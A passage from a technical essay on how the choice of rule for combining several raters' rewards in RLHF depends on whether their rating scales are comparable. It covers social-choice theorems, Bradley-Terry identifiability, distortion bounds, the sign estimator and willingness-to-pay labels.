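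| Divide by 5 | A 2.53, C 1.50, B 0.73 | C 0.90, A 0.67, B 0.66 |

Adding 5 to rater 3's ratings changes the exponential ranking from B, C, A to A, C, B but doesn't change the average's ranking. Multiplying them by 5 changes the average's ranking from A, C, B to B, C, A. In this example, it doesn't change the exponential ranking, but dividing by 5 does. Much smaller changes can also affect the rankings. Under the exponential function, C overtakes B once rater 3's ratings rise by 0.2 points, and A moves into first place after a rise of 3.6. Under the average, C replaces A in first place when rater 3's ratings are multiplied by 1.75, and B replaces C at 2.5.

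### Unknown scales act as unknown weights

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let r_i be the rating that rater i records, and suppose that a_i r_i + b_i is the same judgement on a scale that all raters share, where a_i is positive. The number a_i corrects the rater's unit and b_i corrects the zero point. The sum of the corrected ratings is

(a_1 r_1 + … + a_n r_n) + (b_1 + … + b_n).

The second bracket is the same for every response, so the zero points don't affect the ranking. The units have the same effect as weights. If a developer adds up raw ratings with equal weights and rater 3's true unit is five times as large as the others', rater 3 gets a fifth of the influence equal treatment would require. With explicit weights, only the products w_i a_i matter. A weight of 2 may therefore express a view that rater 1 deserves double influence, or it may correct for a unit twice as large,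 and the ranking doesn't show which.

For the exponential function, each rater's term becomes

exp(α(a_i r_i + b_i)) = exp(α b_i) · exp(α a_i r_i).

In the exponential function, an unknown zero point b_i multiplies rater i's weight by exp(α b_i). At α = −1, adding 5 to rater 3's ratings multiplies that rater's weight by exp(−5), or about 1/148, which is why A's low rating stops mattering. Lowering every rating from one group by 6.9 points at the same α has about the same effect as counting that group a thousand times. An α closer to zero reduces the problem. At α = −0.1, a 5-point error changes a rater's weight by a factor of only 1.65.

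If each rater's unit is unknown, each rater in effect has a separate inequality parameter, α a_i. When we divide rater 3's ratings by 5, their parameter on the old scale changes from −1 to −0.2, and their term for response A shrinks from exp(2) = 7.4 to exp(0.4) = 1.5, which is enough for A to rank above B. As the derivation of the exponential function showed, a rule that gives raters different parameters also violates the shift axiom.

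The sum assumes that people's ratings have comparable units, and the exponential function also assumes that they have comparable zero points. Economists have largely settled how far a rule can avoid both assumptions.

### Ranking rules that survive a change of scale

In 1970 Amartya Sen introduced the social welfare functional, a rule that takes everybody's evaluations of all the options and returns a collective ranking. Two works then turned it into a systematic method: d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, and a paper by Kevin Roberts in 1980. The method starts from a decision about which changes of scale carry no information. If φ_1, …, φ_n is such a change, with one increasing function for each rater, the ranking must survive it:

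r ≽ s exactly when (φ_1(r_1), …, φ_n(r_n)) ≽ (φ_1(s_1), …, φ_n(s_n)).

Suppose, for example, that each rater's zero point is arbitrary, so we may add a different constant to each rater's scale. This can reverse the statement "rater 1 is better off than rater 3", which is therefore meaningless, but it cannot reverse "rater 1 gains more than rater 3 loses". The more ways we may change the raters' scales, the fewer statements remain meaningful and the fewer rules for combining ratings we can use.

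All the theorems below assume at least three responses and a rule that returns a complete and consistent ranking for any ratings. They also assume independence and at least the weaker version of monotonicity. Independence means that the ranking of two responses depends only on the ratings of those two. The weaker version of monotonicity applies when every rater's reward rises. In the table, a and a_i are positive numbers.

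| Comparable between raters | Changes that carry no information | Rules that remain | Further premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | φ_i(r_i), or a_i r_i + b_i | One rater decides | None |
| Differences only | a r_i + b_i | Weighted sum | Continuity |
| Levels only | φ(r_i), the same φ for all | The k-th lowest rating, for a fixed k | Continuity, symmetry |
| Levels only | φ(r_i), the same φ for all | Leximin | Full monotonicity, symmetry, separability, a minimal concern for equality |
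| Levels and differences | a r_i + b | The average plus a term for deviations from it | Continuity |
| Levels and differences in a fixed unit | r_i + b | Exponential function, plain sum | Continuity, full monotonicity, symmetry, separability, the weak transfer principle, three or more raters |
| Ratios to a known zero | a_i r_i, with positive ratings | Nash product | Continuity, full monotonicity |

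Hall and colleagues illustrate the choice with an electricity grid. An operator sometimes has to limit how much solar power households feed into the grid, and each lost kilowatt-hour costs household i an amount θ_i. If every household has the same equipment and tariff, the operator can compare losses and should minimise their total. If the θ_i differ and nobody can verify them, the operator can maximise the product of the amounts households may still feed in. An operator who can only tell which household suffers most should minimise the largest loss. Hall and colleagues recommend publishing the comparability assumption along with the rule.

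### Differences only: the weighted sum

Sums are the only functions whose rankings stay the same when a different constant is added to each rater's ratings. For the case where raters are treated symmetrically, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) give a short proof adapted from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

For example, the lists (4, 4, −2) and (1, 2, 3) have the same total. By symmetry, we can sort each from lowest to highest, which gives (−2, 4, 4) and (1, 2, 3). We then subtract the smaller entry in each position, here −2, 2 and 3, from both lists. This shifts each rater's scale separately, so the ranking stays the same, and the lists become (0, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3), and subtracting 0, 0 and 2 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One more round leaves two lists of zeros, which tie, so the original lists tie too.

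If one list has a larger total, we can lower all its ratings equally until the totals match. The lowered list then ties with the other list, so by monotonicity the original ranks above both. The collective ranking therefore orders lists by their totals, and the proof doesn't use continuity.

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers give a geometric argument that does not assume symmetry. Subtracting s_i from rater i's scale shows that r ≽ s exactly when r − s is at least as good as a list of zeros. The ranking therefore depends on which combinations of gains and losses are acceptable, meaning at least as good as no change. The sum of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable, as are multiples and fractions of each. The acceptable combinations therefore fill one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the slope of that boundary gives the weights w_i. Full monotonicity makes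 all the weights positive, and adding symmetry makes them equal.

These weights stay fixed when the ratings change, so Sen's objection to the weights in Harsanyi's formula does not apply to them. The theorem also meets Sen's other requirement, which Mongin (1994) recounts, that people's utilities be formulated independently. But it requires assuming that these utilities share a common unit.

Separability needed its own axiom when raters shared a scale, but here it follows from the other assumptions. If rater 3 gives two responses the same reward c, adding d − c to all of rater 3's rewards changes both to d without affecting the ranking.

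Comparing totals requires knowing the ratios between gains, such as that a rise from 2 to 4 is worth exactly two rises from 1 to 2, and not only which gain is larger. For example, the lists (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) have equal totals. Replacing every 4 with a 5 keeps the differences between the numbers in the same order, but gives the first list the larger total. If only the order of differences has meaning, then full monotonicity, separability and two weak fairness conditions lead to leximin instead of the sum, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show by adapting an argument of Walter Bossert's.

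### Nothing comparable: one rater decides

Suppose that the units are arbitrary too, so that a_i r_i + b_i is as good a scale for rater i as r_i. Because each rater's scale can still be shifted separately, the ranking must still follow some weighted sum whenever two weighted totals differ. But if two raters both have positive weights, we can find a pair of responses on which they disagree and one of them narrowly prevails. Multiplying the other rater's ratings by a large enough number then reverses the ranking, even though the change carries no information, just as multiplying rater 3's ratings by 5 moved B ahead of A under the plain average. To avoid this, a single rater must have all the weight, and the collective ranking then follows that rater's every strict preference.

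Arrow proved his theorem for ratings that express only an order of preference. Sen extended it to cardinal ratings, which also show how one rater's gains compare with each other. The extension works because comparing one gain with another takes at least three ratings from the same rater, and independence limits the rule to two responses at a time. If an increasing function turns a rater's two ratings, 1 and 4, into p and q, then a straight line with slope (q − p)/3 can do the same. The 1977 paper adds that letting the ranking of a larger subset depend on all the ratings within it does not help, because this condition is equivalent to the one for pairs.

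### Levels only: the worst-off rater decides

If we can tell which of two raters is better off but not by how much, we can transform the ratings with any increasing function, as long as we use the same function for everyone.

Choosing (1, 4) over (0, 5) takes 1 point from the better-off rater and gives the worse-off rater 1 point. Choosing (0.001, 1) over (0, 1000) takes 999 points from the better-off rater and gives the worse-off rater 0.001. One increasing function turns 0, 1, 4 and 5 into 0, 0.001, 1 and 1000, so the rule has to decide both cases the same way. More generally, the 1977 paper shows that under full monotonicity, symmetry and separability, a rule must either always favor the worse-off rater in such conflicts or always favor the better-off one. Ruling out the second option leaves leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare the result to Arrow's dictatorship, with a rank in place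 of a person, because the lowest rank at which the two options differ always decides the choice.

Requiring continuity instead of separability leads to a rule that scores each response by its k-th lowest rating, which could be the lowest, the median or the highest. Hall and colleagues note that only the lowest rating qualifies if the rule must also never penalize a response for shifting something from a better-off rater to a worse-off one.

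D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once one allows any comparisons between people, leximin has no real informational advantage over a sum, although some people might prefer it because it seems to require less information. Comparing levels also requires a stronger assumption than it may appear to. In the running example, leximin ranks the responses B, C, A, but adding 5 to rater 3's scale reverses the ranking to A, C, B, as it does for the exponential function.

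### Levels and differences together

When all raters share a scale whose unit and zero point are both arbitrary, many rules survive. According to Hall and colleagues, they all take the form

W = average + g(r_1 − average, …, r_n − average),

where g doubles when all the deviations double and W still rises with each rater's reward. For instance, halfway between the average and the lowest rating, B scores 1, C scores 0.75 and A scores 0. That rule favours badly served raters without a parameter that depends on the unit.

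If mixing two equally good lists of ratings can never produce a worse one, the only functions left are those that score a response by its lowest weighted average over some fixed set of weights. The exponential function is not one of them, because it adds a penalty to each weighted average before taking the lowest. The penalty is in points of reward and stays the same when the unit changes.

D'Aspremont and Gevers call the variety of possible rules an embarrassment of riches. Requiring separability reduces it drastically, as the result that singled out the weighted sum showed. Without continuity, that result's other premises also allow both leximin and its mirror image, which favours the best off, but otherwise only rules that differ from a weighted sum when two totals tie. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) criticises the whole method for this rigidity.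 He argues that even when levels and differences are both comparable, the feasible rules have to ignore a range of distributional issues.

The exponential function returns once the unit is fixed. Here a statement such as "rater 1 is 2 points better off than rater 3" has an exact meaning, and only the position of the common zero is open. None of the other kinds of comparability on d'Aspremont and Gevers's list provides more information than this one. They also show that the restricted form of separability behind the rank-weighted sums now admits a rank-weighted exponential function as well,

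W = (1/α) · log[λ_1 exp(α r_(1)) + … + λ_n exp(α r_(n))],

where r_(1) is the lowest rating, α is negative, and the weights λ never increase from the worst-off rater to the best-off one. It protects a badly served rater twice, through rank and through the size of the gap.

### Known zeros: the Nash product

The remaining row of the table covers ratings that share a zero but not a unit. Here 0 stands for a specific outcome, such as receiving no answer, and every rater finds every response better than that outcome. If we write r_i = exp(u_i), as in the derivation of the power family, changing the unit of r_i adds a constant to u_i, so each u_i can have its own zero point. By the theorem for differences, responses are then ranked by a weighted sum of the u_i, which is equivalent to ranking them by the Nash product, r_1^(w_1) · … · r_n^(w_n).

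If the fallback outcome in the running example were worth −3 to every rater, the Nash product would rank the responses C, B, A, just as the geometric mean did after we added 3 to every reward. Multiplying rater 3's gains by 5 multiplies all three products by 5, so the ranking doesn't change. The Nash product uses the fallback as a reference point instead of requiring comparable units across raters, so its ranking depends on the fallback's value to each rater.

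D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if each rater's unit can be chosen separately, a shared zero whose position is unknown is equivalent to no comparability at all. We can multiply rater i's ratings by a_i, add 1 to everyone's, and divide rater i's by a_i again. Under these assumptions each step preserves the information in the ratings, but together they add 1/a_i to rater i's ratings, a different constant for each rater.

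### The axioms without a shared scale

Monotonicity depends only on whether each rater prefers one response to another, and separability depends only on whether a rater is indifferent. Increasing changes of scale affect neither, so both axioms keep their full meaning even when ratings can't be compared across raters. Continuity does too, provided that the changes of scale are continuous. But these axioms admit almost any rule, and none of them requires concern for the people whom a response serves badly.

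Symmetry loses its meaning when each rater's scale can change separately. It requires the lists (4, 4, −2) and (−2, 4, 4) to tie, on the assumption that rater 1's 4 equals rater 3's. If we add 5 to rater 3's scale, the same two responses have ratings of (4, 4, 3) and (−2, 4, 9), and symmetry no longer requires a tie. Requiring symmetry anyway leads to absurd results, even with two raters. By symmetry, (0, 1) ties with (1, 0). Separate changes of scale can turn these into any two lists that the raters rank in opposite ways, so all such pairs tie. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore tie with (5, −1), which means they tie with each other, although both raters prefer (1, 1). D'Aspremont and Gevers use a similar argument to prove that every response ties with every other.

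A weaker kind of equal treatment requires only that the collective ranking stay the same if rater 1 and rater 3 exchange all their ratings of all responses. This condition doesn't require comparing one person's ratings with another's, and majority voting and the Borda count both satisfy it without a common scale. Neither contradicts the theorems, because majority voting can produce cycles and the Borda count can rank two responses differently depending on the other responses. For rules that meet the premises behind the table, however, this weaker condition is equivalent to symmetry.

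The transfer principle assumes that we can tell which rater is better off and that the δ points one rater loses are as large as the δ points the other gains. Moving 2 points from rater 1 to rater 3 changed A's ratings from (4, 4, −2) to (2, 4, 0), which is an improvement under the principle. If rater 3's true ratings are 10 points higher, the same transfer changes (4, 4, 8) to (2, 4, 10), which is worse under the principle.

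If only levels are comparable, the closest substitute for the transfer principle is Peter Hammond's equity axiom, under which any gain for the worse-off rater justifies any loss for the better-off one, as long as they do not change places. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the lack of any other limit on the loss controversial. If only differences are comparable, nobody can tell which rater is better off, so an axiom about transfers has to treat both directions alike. The natural candidate, incremental equity, makes every transfer between two raters neutral. Together with monotonicity, it yields the unweighted sum, which is not averse to inequality.

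Comparison data leave each rater's zero point undetermined. This is the usual justification for the shift axiom, which requires ignoring a common shift in everyone's ratings, but it equally supports ignoring a different shift for each rater, and only weighted sums do that. The exponential function assumes that the zero point is arbitrary but the same for everyone. A developer could defend that assumption if all raters used one labelled scale in the same way, but comparisons alone don't support it. Likewise, if the data leave each rater's unit undetermined, there is as much reason to ignore individual changes of unit as common ones, and only dictatorship ignores both individual shifts and individual changes of unit.

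### Rough comparisons

A natural objection is that we know at least something about how one person's gains and losses compare with another's. People make such comparisons every day, and few would doubt that a wrong dosage hurts a patient more than a clumsy sentence annoys an editor.

The theorems do not explain where such comparisons come from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote this as a common criticism of the method and propose a way to compare units of utility. If each person's utility is an amount of money plus a term that depends on other goods, an extra dollar raises everyone's utility by 1 whatever else they have, so a difference of 1 means the same for everyone. They generalise this to any operation on outcomes that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. For reward models, a fixed cut in waiting time might be such an operation, if it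 improved every answer by the same amount for every rater. A planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, has to add up the utilities.

Two people can have the same preferences and still lack a common unit under this theory, if one person's utility is a curved function of the other's. When several operations qualify, the resulting sums generally differ, so choosing one is a further decision. The theory also assumes that outcomes vary continuously, as quantities of goods do. It determines utilities only up to an additive constant, so it does not provide a common zero point for the exponential function.

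In 1970, Sen developed partial comparability, which allows a range of possible units for each rater instead of one exact unit. It ranks one option above another only if the option's sum is at least as high for every combination of units in the range. If the range includes all positive units, the method ranks only the pairs on which no two raters disagree. It ranks more pairs as better knowledge of the units narrows the range, and ranks every pair if only one combination is left.

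In the running example, the sum ranks the responses A, C, B as long as no rater's unit is more than 1.75 times as large as another's. If the units might differ by a factor of 2.2, C still certainly beats B, but A could come first or last. With the exponential function at α = −1 and equal units, A comes last as long as no two raters' zero points differ by more than 2.3 points. To be sure that B beats C, we would need to know the zero points to within 0.2 points, because those two responses are close. Rough knowledge of the zero points is enough to rank A last because it serves one rater very badly.

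Reinforcement learning requires a number for every response, so it cannot use such an incomplete ranking directly. A developer could compute the reward with the most plausible units and zero points, then check which prompts have a different highest-scoring response under other units and zero points in the range.

A large number of raters may also help. Suppose that the peculiarities of people's scales are unrelated to how well the responses truly serve them. Let u_i be rater i's reward on the shared scale, so that the recorded rating is r_i = (u_i − b_i)/a_i. The average recorded gap between two responses is then close to the average true gap multiplied by the average of 1/a_i, which is the same for every pair, so the plain average still ranks the responses correctly. For the exponential function with equal units, set to 1,

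average of exp(α r_i) ≈ [average of exp(−α b_i)] · [average of exp(α u_i)],

and the first factor is the same for every response, so differences in zero points cancel as well. Differences in units do not cancel, because a_i then divides u_i inside the exponent.

Both functions assume that how people use the rating scale is unrelated to which answers they want. If a group that wants different answers also rates more harshly, the exponential function gives its preferences extra weight. If such a group uses only the middle of the scale, the weighted sum gives its preferences too little weight.

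## What comparisons and rating scales reveal about units and zero points

Most developers have only comparisons to show how one rater's unit and zero point relate to another's. Others collect numerical ratings or ask raters how much an improvement would be worth to them. Each kind of data determines part of this relationship, but only under assumptions about how people answer.

### A separate constant for every rater and prompt

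Suppose every rater has compared every pair of responses so many times that we know their choice probabilities exactly. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt x. We can therefore add any constant c_i(x) to rater i's rewards for that prompt without changing these probabilities.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that, for a single reward model, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined may differ for every prompt, and that any non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to it. With several raters, the constant may also differ for every rater. More comparisons would not determine these constants, because nobody compares answers to different prompts, and no comparison shows whether rater 1 is better served than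 rater 3. A trained reward model still returns a definite number for each response, but training sets its constants arbitrarily.

An unknown zero point is harmless when there is only one rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a theorem that exact choice probabilities determine the rewards up to an additive constant, which does not affect the optimal policy. The raters' constants are also harmless in a weighted sum, because they add the same amount to the collective reward of every response to the prompt.

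In the exponential function, each rater's constant acts as an unintended weight on that rater, as unknown zero points do in general, and this weight can change between prompts. The table shows the trained policies for the running example when only rater 3's constant changes, with equal reference probabilities, β = 0.5 and α = −1.

| Constant added for rater 3 | Plain average: A, B, C | Exponential: A, B, C |
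|---|---|---|
| +5 | 66.5%, 9.0%, 24.5% | 86.0%, 1.2%, 12.8% |
| 0 | 66.5%, 9.0%, 24.5% | 1.2%, 54.2%, 44.6% |
| −5 | 66.5%, 9.0%, 24.5% | 0.2%, 87.6%, 12.1% |

All three rows fit rater 3's comparisons equally well. If the reward model's constant for rater 3 happened to be +5 on one prompt and −5 on the next, the policy would nearly ignore rater 3's preferences on the first prompt and follow them on the second, even though nothing about the rater had changed. A constant would be harmless only if all raters shared it. Using the exponential function therefore requires knowing the differences between the raters' constants for each prompt, and comparisons give no information about those differences.

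### Consistency looks like intensity

Comparisons do show how one gap between a rater's rewards relates to another. They also seem to give the gaps a definite size, but that size comes from an assumption about noise. Let u_i be rater i's reward on a scale that all raters share, and suppose that the rater chooses y over y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(s_i · [u_i(y) − u_i(y′)]),

where s_i measures how consistently the rater answers. The standard formula has no s_i. Fitting it to rater i's choices gives r_i = s_i u_i, plus a constant. Doubling a rater's consistency has exactly the same effect on the data as doubling everything that the rater has at stake, so the standard formula treats a more consistent rater as one who cares more.

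Suppose two raters have equal stakes in responses D and E, and response F is a compromise. Rater 1 reads carefully (s_1 = 2) and chooses D over E 98 per cent of the time. Rater 2 is in a hurry (s_2 = 0.5) and chooses E over D only 73 per cent of the time. We assume the zero points are known and use α = −1.

| Response | True rewards | Fitted rewards | Plain average, true and fitted | Exponential, true and fitted |
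|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 0 | 4, 0 | 1.00, 2.00 | 0.57, 0.67 |
| E | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.38 |
| F | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.65 |

Under the plain average, D and E tie on the true rewards, but on the fitted rewards D scores four times as high as E, and E also falls below the compromise. The exponential function should choose F, but on the fitted rewards it chooses D. Both rules give rater 1 an advantage for answering carefully. Rater 2 might be tired or reading in a second language, and neither is a reason to give their interests less weight.

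The same confusion can arise between two prompts judged by one person. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. In both cases, raters would choose the corrected version nearly every time, so Bradley-Terry training would treat the two improvements as equally important. Similarly, Dai and Fleisig note that someone may prefer both longer answers and answers without gendered stereotypes, but care far more that the model learns the second preference.

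The fitted gaps also depend on the shape of the curve that links rewards to choices. In an example from *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70 per cent of comparisons, 2 to 3 in 80 per cent, and 1 to 3 in 90.3 per cent. The logistic curve explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight segments explains them just as well with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The two sets differ in more than their unit, because the upper gap is 61 per cent of the lower one in the first set and 67 per cent in the second. This can change the best policy. A lottery that gives outcome 1 with a probability of 61 per cent and outcome 3 otherwise is slightly worse than a certain outcome 2 under the logistic curve, and slightly better under the other. (The printed example has these two probabilities the wrong way round.)

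Fitting each rater separately lets consistent raters dominate, whereas pooling all raters' comparisons limits how much any rater can contribute, however much they have at stake. *The Sign Estimator* analyses rewards that are linear in a response's features, when the feature differences between two responses are normally distributed. Pooled training then averages the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by the variance of their choices, which is low for people who answer consistently. Although the paper concludes that pooled training ignores the most consistent raters in the limit, their influence (the weight multiplied by the fitted rewards) levels off instead of vanishing, because the weight falls only about as fast as the fitted rewards grow. A rater's influence is 0.21 if their reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, 0.39 if it is 10, and 0.40 if it is 100.

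### Equal win rates, different totals

Even if all raters are equally consistent, pooled comparisons do not determine how much a response is worth to the group. A response's win rate against another is the average of the raters' choice probabilities. Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that unless the curve linking rewards to choices is a straight line, two sets of rewards can produce the same win rate but different totals.

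The average rate at which raters choose y over y′ does not determine how much better y is in total. If two raters both prefer y by 1 point, each chooses it 73.1 per cent of the time, and y is better by 2 points in total. If instead rater 1 prefers y by 5 points and rater 2 prefers y′ by an eighth of a point, they choose y 99.3 and 46.9 per cent of the time, respectively. The average is still 73.1 per cent, but y is now better by 4.9 points in total.

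The win rate still favours the right response in both cases. With two equally weighted raters it always does, because the logistic curve is symmetric, so the average probability exceeds one half exactly when the gaps add up to more than zero. This is not guaranteed when the camps differ in size. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70 per cent of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30 per cent oppose it. The option wins at least 51 per cent of comparisons however strongly the minority objects, so pooled training recommends it even if each objector would lose 100 points.

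Inequality-averse rules need still more information. Halpern and colleagues describe one response that is worth 2 to everybody and another that is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Each wins half the comparisons, as it would if everybody were indifferent. The plain average scores both at 2, so it is correct to treat them as a tie under that rule. The exponential function with α = −1 scores the equal response at 2 and the divisive one at 1.57. A developer with only one comparison per rater can't tell whether this difference exists.

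A second comparison from each rater shows which preferences occur together in the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of rater types, and that asking for the best of three responses has a similar effect. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is. In principle, a developer could then optimise any welfare function. But the raters' choices still depend only on differences in reward, so the zero points must come from the form of the model. For instance, if a model makes every reward a weighted sum of the response's features, then a response whose features are all 0 has a reward of 0 for every rater. The comparisons cannot confirm that such a response would leave everyone equally well off.

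### How much welfare can be lost

Economists and computer scientists use distortion to measure how much missing information can worsen a decision. Dai and Fleisig suggested adapting the idea to RLHF in 2024, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out the theory in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues assume all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a common steepness k, so that P(y ≻ y′) = σ(k · [u_i(y) − u_i(y′)]).

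If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

even with unlimited data. To see why, take k = 5 and divide the population into two groups. A fifth of the people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four fifths value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Members of the small group choose a over another response 99.3 per cent of the time. Members of the large group choose the other response 62 per cent of the time. These tendencies almost exactly balance, and adjusting the small group to 19.9 per cent makes every win rate one half. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If a is one of a hundred responses, the data offer no way to find it, and a guess will almost certainly miss it.

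The loss arises because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. The large group's utility gap is a tenth of the small group's, but it shifts a choice probability a quarter as much. The bound is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1. The example approaches this bound as the large group's utilities shrink towards zero.

The next table gives the bound for three values of k. The last column shows an upper limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for pooled Bradley-Terry training without a KL constraint.

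| Steepness k | How often a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse, because when people almost always choose the response they like better, their choices no longer show how much better they like it. If each person answered the same questions many times, their choice rates would reveal their utilities up to a constant, but a typical dataset has only one answer per question.

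Nash learning from human feedback attains the lowest possible distortion, even when the policy must stay close to a reference model. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. Pooled training does much worse when the policy must stay close to the reference model, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, raters see a response c far more often than a or b, so the rewards of a and b mostly reflect how often each beats c. A tiny minority that loves b can give it slightly more of those wins, although a has a far higher average utility. If the reference model hardly ever produces c, training is in effect choosing between a and b, and it selects b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference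 model itself.

These are worst cases, and information about the raters can improve on them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy treat users differently depending on their groups, which may overlap. Their method keeps the same bound for each group, and the distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using other ratings to measure welfare. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

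Distortion results assume a shared utility scale from the start, so they do not avoid the problem of comparing people. They fix a common unit by limiting everyone's utility to the range from 0 to 1 and giving everyone the same k. The ratio also depends on the zero point. If the zero in the two-group example were half a point lower, the average utilities would be 0.70 and 0.58 and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2, even though the raters' choices would be the same. The bounds therefore show how much a developer can lose when the assumptions needed to add utilities are correct. An incorrect assumption about units would add to the loss.

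### What the sign estimator recovers

Stronger assumptions about how people differ can rule out the worst cases. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the population average. If the average utility gap in favor of y is m, every rater with a gap of m + e is matched by another with a gap of m − e. The two gaps add up to 2m, so by the rule for two equally weighted raters, their average probability of choosing y exceeds one half exactly when m is positive. The whole population consists of such pairs, so the majority's choice is also the response with the higher average utility.

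The estimator therefore uses only whether each win rate is above or below one half, not its size. It looks for the reward function that ranks the responses correctly in as many recorded comparisons as possible, instead of minimising the logistic loss. The number of correct rankings is hard to optimise directly, so the implementation replaces it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. If utilities are linear in a response's features, the method recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length. Multiplying all rewards by the same number has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that number, so a developer can make up for the missing length by trying several values of β.

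The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person would be to prefer one answer to the other. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 12 per cent of pairs with standard training and about 8 per cent with the sign estimator. The simulated preferences were not symmetric, so the method tolerates some violation of its main assumption. It also did better than a method that sorts raters into two, three or five hidden groups, although it does not need to know who made which comparison.

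The sign estimator follows the majority, so it cannot help when a minority has much more at stake. In the case where 70 per cent gain 1 point and 30 per cent lose a great deal, the majority's choice is wrong. The same problem affects the college applicants who need to hear about the Pell Grant. The experiment also derived its "true" utilities from choice probabilities, so it counted more consistent personas as having stronger preferences. Finally, the estimator recovers only an average, while the exponential function also requires information about how unequally a response serves people.

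### Ratings and sums of money

Numerical ratings avoid these difficulties only if raters use the scale in the same way. When rater 1 gives an answer 6 out of 7 and rater 3 gives it 2, the gap may partly reflect different ways of using the scale. Some people reserve the end points for extraordinary cases, others use them freely, and some give high marks to almost everything. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, and they can differ between countries as well as between individuals.

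Suppose rater 1 rates three answers 1, 4 and 7, and rater 3 rates them 3, 4 and 5. Rater 1 may care three times as much about the differences, or may just use more of the scale. Likewise, a rater whose average is 2 points below everyone else's may be a harsh marker or may be getting worse answers. Asking everyone to rate the same answers does not separate the two explanations, because an answer can be good for one person and bad for another. Telling them apart would require items known to be equally good for everyone, and for matters of taste it is hard to say what those would be.

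Having many raters helps only if how people use the scale is unrelated to what they want, but people from the same background may share both a way of using the scale and a view of what makes a good answer.

The ends of the scale cause a further problem, even if everyone uses the middle in the same way. Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 7, and three raters give one answer 5, 5 and 1 and another answer 2 each. At α = −1, the exponential function scores the first answer 2.06 and the second 2.00. If the scale had continued below 1, the third rater might have given the first answer −3, which would lower its score to −1.90, far below the second answer's. The first answer has the higher plain average either way, at 3.67 on the recorded ratings and 2.33 on the extended ones. A lower limit on ratings therefore hides the losses that the exponential function should weigh most heavily. An upper limit affects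 the exponential function less, because ratings near the top contribute little to its sum, but it can hide large gains that a weighted sum would count.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with another. The dataset contains over 25,000 such judgements about conversations from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data. The labellers reported that each judgement took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. In one case, a labeller valued replacing a meaningless error message with a full answer at 6.34. In another, replacing an adequate answer with a somewhat more formal and informative one was valued at 0.13. Because labellers judge every pair in the same currency, the amounts also show which prompts matter more.

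The stated amounts do not fit the Bradley-Terry assumption well. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the assumption implies a logistic distribution of reward gaps, whereas the measured distribution is more peaked and has thinner tails. They also trained one model on the amounts and another on ordinary choices. On judgements held out from both, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 56 per cent lower squared error. This comparison somewhat favours that model, since only it was trained to predict money, but the result suggests that the amounts contain information that choices lack.

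Money is still not a neutral unit for comparisons between people. Someone with a small income may offer less than a rich person for an improvement that matters just as much to them. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes this effect but would also remove a real difference in how much the labellers care. This does not matter for their purpose, which is to learn a single developer's preferences, not to weigh people against each other. The labellers also stated amounts without paying them. The amount stated for replacing one answer with another measures the difference in value between the two, so, like a comparison, it does not determine the zero point.

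### What each kind of data identifies

The last column of the table lists the rules for which the data are sufficient, provided that the assumption holds.

| Data | Assumption | What a developer can learn | Sufficient for |
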